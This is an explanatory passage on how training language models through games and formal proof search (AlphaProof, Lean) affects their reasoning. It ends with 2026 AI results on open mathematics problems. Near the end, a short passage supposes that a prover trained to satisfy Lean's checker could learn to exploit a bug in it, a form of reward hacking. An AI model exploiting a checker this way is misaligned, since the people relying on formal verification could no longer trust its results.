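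Liu and colleagues think the games teach habits such as case analysis, which means working through each possibility in turn. For example, a poker player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet loses one chip by folding and two by calling, so folding is better. A language model that classified the transcripts found case analysis in 72 percent of games late in training and 71 percent of mathematics solutions. These similar rates don't show that the games taught the habit, since case analysis is common in mathematical writing. The tests also scored only final answers, so they don't show whether the cases were complete or the steps valid.

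#### Arcade games

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text, on two games. One was a version of Snake with two competing snakes, and the other was Rotation, where the model has to decide whether an object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. Training on both games raised its average score on three visual mathematics tests from 47.7 to 50.6 percent. Its score on college-level questions from many subjects rose from 45.7 to 47.7 percent.

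The controls, which used only Snake, are more informative. Geometry is tested separately, and the block scenes require counting and arithmetic with simple 3D objects.

| Training on Snake | Mathematics | Block scenes | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 54.9% | 44.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning hints | 49.4% | 82.6% | 55.0% |
| The same without the hints | 48.0% | 80.4% | 50.1% |
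| The same with random moves marked as correct | 47.5% | 55.4% | 47.5% |
| Imitation of correct moves | 38.0% | 71.5% | 32.1% |

When random moves counted as correct, the model still practised writing answers in the required format but gained almost nothing, so the gains required useful feedback about the game. But another language model had written the hints, which included advice to find the nearest apple by calculating distances on the grid. Without the hints, the mathematics score rose by only 0.3 points. A similar model trained on mathematics problems scored 79.3 percent on block scenes, so the large gain there isn't specific to games.

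#### Games against mathematics and code

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *GlyphBench*. They trained three copies of Qwen3.5-4B with the same reinforcement learning recipe, one on 100 games displayed as grids of text symbols, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. All three then answered 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection covering algebra, geometry, graphs and puzzles.

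| Training | Reasoning Gym accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| Programming | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

Training on games gave the largest gain, but training on mathematics gave 84 percent as much, so most of the improvement doesn't require games. The 1.19-point lead for games has a 95 percent interval of 0.38 to 2.02, which covers variation between test problems but not between training runs. The games could generate new situations indefinitely, while the mathematics run used 100 problems. If that run was the same length, the model answered each problem about a thousand times, and a larger set might have taught it more. The changes on separate tests of competition mathematics and software engineering were inconclusive.

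### New abilities or old ones

All these models were trained on a great deal of text, including mathematics, before they played any games. Game training may therefore have made them better at using what they had already learned. It may also have taught them to follow instructions or write longer answers, and these explanations can overlap.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that part of the gain came from following instructions better. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5 percent of tic-tac-toe games against a stronger language model, while a program that chose moves at random won 24.5 percent, so the base model was probably giving many unusable answers. It also won only 0.2 percent of games of Pig Dice, a simple dice game. After training on tic-tac-toe alone, it won 97.6 percent of its Pig Dice games, the same as the ordinary instruction-trained model, which the researchers had not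 trained on games.

A model that already follows instructions has less to gain from learning to give usable answers. This would explain why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2.0 points and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B only 1.4. But learning to give usable answers can't explain all the gains from self-play, because imitating winning games should also teach a model to do that, and self-play beat imitation for all five models.

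Longer answers are harder to rule out as an explanation for higher scores. Xie and colleagues found that the changes that improved test scores also lengthened the model's answers during training, and they didn't test the effect of length separately. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, answers stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters while the average test score rose from 40 to 47 percent, so steadily longer answers don't explain that gain.

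They also found that the model needed to write out some of its reasoning. Their method keeps a running average of results for each game and each side, and rewards the model only for doing better than that average. If the first player averages +0.4 at tic-tac-toe, a first-player win counts as 1 − 0.4 = +0.6. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 percent.

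#### Starting from little chess knowledge

Chess makes it easier to test how much reinforcement learning depends on what a model already knows. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. They compared rewarding only the correct move with rewarding each move by a strong chess network's estimate of the chance of winning. The second method usually worked better, but accuracy levelled off at 25 to 30 percent, compared with 66.5 percent for chess models rated 1,800. Showing the models 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 before reinforcement learning didn't raise this limit.

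The models knew very little chess to begin with. Given a position and up to five moves, none ever wrote out the resulting position correctly. Hwang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can't supply basic knowledge missing from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. This is more plausible for short training runs like theirs, but it is too broad for reinforcement learning in general, because AlphaZero started with random moves and learned chess over 44 million games.

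Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch on human chess games. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before moving, and finally used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. Models that predicted human moves better before reinforcement learning also did better after it.

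Shen and colleagues measured how often a model solved a puzzle in one attempt (pass@1) and how often it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16). Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 substantially, but pass@16 hardly changed in the larger models. A model that solves a puzzle 30 percent of the time already has a 99.7 percent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁶) of at least one success in 16 attempts. Raising its success rate to 80 percent therefore makes it much more reliable but hardly affects pass@16.

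This suggests that the training mostly makes models choose solutions they could already find, but its effect on individual moves varied with the difficulty of the puzzle. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had almost no probability before, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. Gains on some puzzles can therefore cancel out losses on others in the overall pass@16 figure. The study provides evidence both for and against the objection, although it tested models only on the task they had practised.

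*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) found a larger change after training a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles whose answers must satisfy a list of constraints. The share of very hard mathematics problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16 to 36 percent. A model that had only become more consistent would show a much smaller rise. But the training combined worked examples with reinforcement learning, so this figure doesn't show which was responsible. Whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve is "actively debated", according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026).

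### General models on Go problems and other games

Language models can also attempt games without special training. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 600 life-and-death problems in Go. In one version the model chose from four moves, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, and in the other it had to find the move itself. For comparison, the researchers ran KataGo and a tree search without a neural network, each with 200 passes per problem.

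| Solver | Easy, four choices | Easy, open | Hard, four choices | Hard, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 65% | 33% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52% | 28% | 34% | 4% |
| Tree search without a network | 33% | 5% | 22% | 1% |
| KataGo | 97% | 49% | 58% | 43% |

KataGo did far better than Gemini on hard open problems. Gemini did better on easy ones, possibly because KataGo selects moves to win the whole game and may play elsewhere on a nearly empty board.

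Bai and colleagues also measured how efficiently each system searched. They used another language model to turn the written reasoning into a tree of moves and judgements, then calculated a score:

search efficiency = 100 × (0.5(1 − W) + 0.3F + 0.2(1 − R))

W is the share of effort spent on wrong first moves, F measures whether the system considered the correct move first, and R measures how late it considered that move. A system that considers the correct move first but spends half its effort on wrong ones scores 100 × (0.25 + 0.3 + 0.2), or 75.

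On hard open problems, KataGo scored 41.5, Gemini 15.4, the search without a network 13.4 and Kimi 10.4. By this measure, the language models searched about as inefficiently as the search without a network, which has no knowledge of Go. Yet Gemini solved 19 times as many problems as that search, so the score misses much of what Gemini does well. One reason may be that Gemini shows only a summary of its reasoning. The score also depends on finding the correct move, so we would expect it to rise with accuracy even if it measured nothing else about the search.

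The amount of work differed even more. Kimi wrote an average of nearly 32,000 tokens, or pieces of words, per hard open problem, but its reasoning contained only about 27 moves and judgements. The tree search without a network built trees with more than 11,000 positions. Language models therefore need some way to pick out the moves worth examining, much as AlphaZero needs its priors. Bai and colleagues read the failed attempts and found models that never considered the right move, lost track of the stones or didn't check the opponent's best reply. The accuracy figures count only the first move, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model checked every reply.

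Results for general models playing full games of chess are older. *ChessArena* (2025) had language models play chess against each other and found "substantial room for improvement" in their strategic reasoning. In the same paper, training a Qwen3-8B model on chess made it significantly stronger.

Newer models have played Craftax, a survival game with nine floors to explore. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score depended heavily on how they presented the game. The model earned 11.4 percent of the maximum reward when it saw the map as a grid of symbols, 3.7 percent when it saw an image, and 0.3 percent with the game's original text description. The game itself didn't change, so much of the difficulty was working out where things were.

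With the symbol grid and its maximum amount of reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15.8 percent. GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4 percent with the same setup, but it played only one game, so its score is only a rough estimate of how well it usually plays. A program helped both models by keeping notes on plans and landmarks and giving advice for each floor, so these scores don't measure how well either model would work out an unfamiliar game alone.

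## The same method applied to formal proof

Programmers can apply the same training method directly to proofs, rather than moving a game-playing network to a new task. DeepMind did this with AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose proof checker rejects any invalid step.

### Turning a proof into a game

In the proof game, a position consists of the facts known so far and the goals that remain. A move is a proof step, which Lean users call a tactic. The player wins when Lean accepts a step that leaves no goals.

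Suppose p stands for "n is a multiple of 4" and q for "n is even". We know p, we know that p implies q, and we want to prove q. In Lean, the problem and a two-step proof look like this:

```
example (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hpq : p → q) : q := by
  apply hpq
  exact hp
```

The first line gives the known facts the names hp and hpq, and states the goal, q.

| Step | What it does | Still to prove |
|---|---|---|
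| start | | q |
| apply hpq | uses "p implies q", so that proving p is enough | p |
| exact hp | uses the known fact p | nothing |

A player who began with "exact hp" would get an error message, because hp proves p and the goal is q. Lean would accept the step "exfalso", which replaces any goal with a contradiction, because anything follows from a contradiction. But the known facts here don't contradict each other, so the player could never finish the proof. A prover has to learn to avoid such steps, as a chess program learns to avoid legal moves that lose.

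Some steps leave several goals. For example, the step "constructor" splits the goal "p and q" into p and q, and we have to prove both. A goal is therefore provable if some step leaves only provable goals. A forced mate has the same form, with Black's replies in place of the goals a step leaves.

A proof search needs only one step that works for each goal, so it can drop the alternatives once it finds one. But it must prove every subgoal that step creates, just as an exact solver for a board game must consider every reply the opponent could make. Lean rejects a proof that leaves out any subgoal.

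A Go position has at most 362 moves, whereas a Lean step can contain any formula, including an intermediate claim nobody has thought of before. The network therefore has to write steps rather than assign a probability to each move on a list. AlphaZero's search will eventually visit any move with a prior above zero, but a proof search can try only the steps the network writes.

Theorem proving also has no opponent. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the program, so the games stay roughly even. A theorem's difficulty is fixed, and a program that never completes a proof has no successes to learn from. Developers therefore need another source of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard.

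### HyperTree Proof Search

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lacroix and colleagues, 2022) adapted AlphaZero's search to this kind of tree. Each pass of AlphaZero's search follows a single line of play, whereas each pass of HyperTree Proof Search chooses one step per goal and follows all of that step's subgoals, tracing a branching structure the researchers call a hypertree. The network generates new steps for the unexamined goals at the ends of the branches. The program then updates its values and visit counts from those goals back to the original theorem.

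Lample and colleagues score a step by multiplying its subgoals' chances of being proved, because the step succeeds only if all of them are proved. Suppose one step leaves three goals, and the network gives them chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Another step leaves a single goal with a chance of 0.5. Multiplying gives the first step 0.16, so the search ranks the second step higher. Averaging would give the first step 0.67 and rank it higher, although its third goal will probably fail.

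Their program proved 65.4 percent of a held-out set of theorems from Metamath, another formal proof library, and 82.6 percent after they let it keep training on its own attempts at those theorems. Research on tree search for proofs continues. *Reap* (2026), for example, studies a Monte Carlo proof search that uses a lightweight model.

### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof's network is a language model with an encoder that reads the current Lean position and a decoder that writes possible next steps. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on an account by AlphaProof co-developer Julian Schrittwieser, describes each node in the search tree as a partly finished proof. When a step leaves several goals, the search adds a product node, which passes the value of the hardest one up the tree, because a proof is only as close to completion as its hardest part. In the example above, the first step would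 get 0.2.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the training, which ran for weeks before the contest:

1. A version of the language model Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean.
2. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each formal statement.
3. Lean checked the result, and each verified proof went into the network's training data.
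4. The improved network tried harder problems.

The translation produced 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025), or about 80 for each original problem. Some translations were bound to be wrong, but a wrong translation can still be useful for training. If it omits a condition and the statement becomes false, AlphaProof can earn its reward by disproving the statement.

The reward is much more reliable than in Nim, where self-play gives many positions the wrong label. When Lean accepts a proof, every goal in it is provable. Failed searches are less informative, because the statement may be false or AlphaProof may have missed the proof.

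#### Practising on variants of one problem

During the contest, AlphaProof generated variations of the problems it had not yet solved, tried to prove them, and trained on the proofs it found. A variation might add an assumption or weaken the conclusion. Training requires successful proofs, and these easier variations can provide them when the original problem is too hard.

Rute (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, explains why training on the problem could be powerful. If a model makes many independent attempts at a proof, nothing it finds in one attempt helps with the next. A tree search is more efficient because attempts can share their opening steps, but discoveries in one branch don't help in another. Training changes the network, so a technique that worked in one branch can make similar steps more likely in every branch. AlphaZero's network, by contrast,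 stays the same throughout a game.

#### The 2024 Olympiad

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program, solved the geometry problem. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof earned 21 of those points.

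People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days to solve some of them, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof also had help finding answers. One problem asked for all pairs of positive integers with a certain property. Lean can check a proof that (1, 1) is the only such pair, but a person or program has to propose that answer first. A separate Gemini model with access to Python generated hundreds of candidate answers for such problems, according to a passage from the research paper reproduced in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025).

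Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. They found that AlphaProof still had limitations on other kinds of difficult problems, according to Nature Asia.

Within those limits, AlphaProof shows that the training method can produce deductions. It used AlphaZero's combination of learning and search, and its accepted proofs hold in every case they cover. But it started with a language model that had already learned from human text.

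### From competition problems to open ones

By late 2026, AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63 percent of the problems as fully solved and 27 percent as solved in special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced a publishable result for roughly one in eleven. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt.

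#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every setting can take 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods existed, but the hypothesis held that any method's running time must still grow exponentially with n. OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially.

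Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which credits an internal Claude model with finding the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Самойлова (2026) reports in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* that the two companies reached the result independently. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

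OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker time limit than the paper's main theorem. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. So the result depends entirely on an argument about inputs too large to store, and nobody could have discovered it by running the algorithm and noticing that it was fast.

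#### The Riemann hypothesis

The 1859 Riemann hypothesis implies the best possible limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. Computers had confirmed trillions of cases without an exception, but that was only inductive evidence. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof discovered with Claude.

In a letter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he had the idea of combining two methods from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. He writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced" him, and that it suggested a crucial quantity in the argument, the length of a chain of constructions called theta lifts.

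The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. There is no ordinary paper, and Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Although anyone can inspect any step, the proof is too long for anyone to read in full.

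Mathematicians therefore relied on software. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
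- Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

#### Counting the results

These famous cases are part of a broader change. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Counterexamples made up a similar share of OpenAI's October release, at 78 of 372.

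A program can sometimes find a counterexample by testing a huge number of candidates, without any general argument. But testing cases one at a time can't prove a theorem about all numbers or all graphs, because there are infinitely many. Most of the new results therefore can't come from testing examples alone, though a program may still use trial and error to find a proof.

### What is known about the training

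It would be easy to credit AlphaZero's method with all of this, but the evidence for it stops with AlphaProof.

| System | Training | Tree search | Formal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperTree Proof Search | human proofs, then its own searches | yes | yes |
| AlphaProof | pre-trained language model, then AlphaZero's method | yes | Lean |
| OpenAI's model, October results | details not public | not known | Lean for 42% of results |
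| OpenAI's model, Exponential Time Hypothesis | details not public | not known | Lean |
| Anthropic's model, Exponential Time Hypothesis | details not public | not known | not known |
| Claude, Riemann hypothesis | details not public | not known | Lean |

Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI released prompts and compressed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its October proofs. They estimate that each result took about as much computation as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which rules out a team of thousands of agents but not some kind of search within one agent's work.

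The companies probably used reinforcement learning, since it is now a standard part of training language models. But reinforcement learning doesn't require tree search. The Stratego program DeepNash, for example, uses reinforcement learning without it. A language model can also try an approach in writing, find a problem and go back, without a program that keeps a tree of positions and counts visits.

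### Has the network learned to deduce?

These results may show that the networks have learned deduction, or the networks may only propose steps, with the result counting as a proof because the checker verifies it. On the second interpretation, AlphaProof is much like AlphaZero, where a trained network suggests promising moves and programmed rules determine the winner.

AlphaProof's published proofs have all passed Lean's checker, so they would be valid even if its network were terrible. Any proof Lean accepted from a program that chose steps at random would also be valid, though such proofs would be rare. AlphaProof's results therefore can't settle whether it reasons logically or combines learned patterns with search. A better test is to remove the checker and measure how often the proofs are still correct.

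In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary language, without Lean. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes a later model, M3, that exceeded the gold threshold on the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad and the 2026 US Olympiad. MiniMax trained M3 to write proofs with another model as the judge, and used an evolutionary search to select and improve its attempts. The judge was also a trained network that can make mistakes, so it couldn't guarantee that a proof was correct.

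OpenAI's October release is a harder test, because nobody could have written the solutions down in advance. About 216 of the 372 results had no complete Lean proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14 others. Even if all 17 of these proofs were among the results without a complete Lean proof, about 92 percent of those results had been neither withdrawn nor repaired by then.

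Long proofs need very reliable steps to be correct 92 percent of the time. If a proof has 100 steps and each is correct 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole proof is correct only 37 percent of the time. To reach 92 percent, each step has to be correct about 99.9 percent of the time. The model may well achieve this by rereading and correcting its drafts, as people do, but it then has to recognise invalid steps without a proof checker.

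The 92 percent figure is probably too high. Four days is a short time to check research mathematics, and OpenAI chose which of about 4,000 attempts to publish, so people or other software may have removed many bad proofs. Leech and colleagues also point out that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Still, a network that could only guess plausible steps wouldn't produce hundreds of new proofs that mostly pass a few days of expert checking.

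A proof that reuses an old technique is still a deduction if its steps hold in the new setting, so a model's reuse of arguments from its training text doesn't count against the view that it reasons logically. The mathematician Roman Sauer gives an example of such reuse in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He found a favourite technique of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The technique was human, but the model worked out how to apply it to both problems. Sauer remarks that mathematicians are also said to reuse a few tricks throughout their careers.

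The evidence therefore favours the view that these models have learned to deduce, though fallibly. The second reading is right that certainty comes from the checkers. Readers would have little reason to trust a 17-million-line proof on Claude's word if checkers had not accepted it. But that reading explains less well where the proofs come from, because the network writes them and the checker only accepts or rejects them.

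#### Two places where an error can remain

A theorem with a checked proof doesn't become false when someone finds a new case, whereas KataGo could still lose to a new ring attack after its developers had defended against an earlier one. However, the formal statement might not mean what people think it means, or the checker itself could be wrong.

Training worsens the second problem because it rewards whatever the checker accepts. A prover that found a bug in Lean could learn to exploit it, as Wang and colleagues' adversary learned to exploit KataGo. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's core checker and similar programs after AI models became good at looking for them. Breitner hadn't seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to.

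Breitner's new checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is consistent. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. The checks also ran on an exported copy that couldn't execute code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with them.

### What remains of the warning from Nim

AlphaProof used AlphaZero's method and proved Olympiad theorems that hold for infinitely many cases. So even if self-play can't learn a simple rule based on parity, as Zhou and Riis's results suggest, it would be wrong to conclude that this kind of training is generally unsuited to mathematics. The results of 2026 show how far AI has come in mathematics, but they aren't direct evidence about AlphaZero's method as long as the training is unknown.

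The proof game avoids several of the difficulties found in Nim. A Nim network has to give the right answer for each position in one evaluation, so it needs to compute the parities internally. A prover can instead write one argument about binary digits that covers every position. The proof language can already express concepts such as "every number" and "digit", while the Nim program received only a string of counters. The labels from completed proofs are also correct.

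This approach is close to the combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning that Zhou and Riis recommended. Lean supplies the symbols and the rules for using them, and the network learns which steps to try. The work on formal proof does not affect their narrower finding about a small program that sees only positions and game results.

AlphaProof also worked on statements that people or other models had given it. To learn Nim the way a mathematician does, a program would have to discover that the nim-sum decides the game before it could try to prove this. Current models have discovered theorems, so they can very probably find such rules for unfamiliar games. But they would start with a large part of human mathematics, whereas the Nim program started with none.
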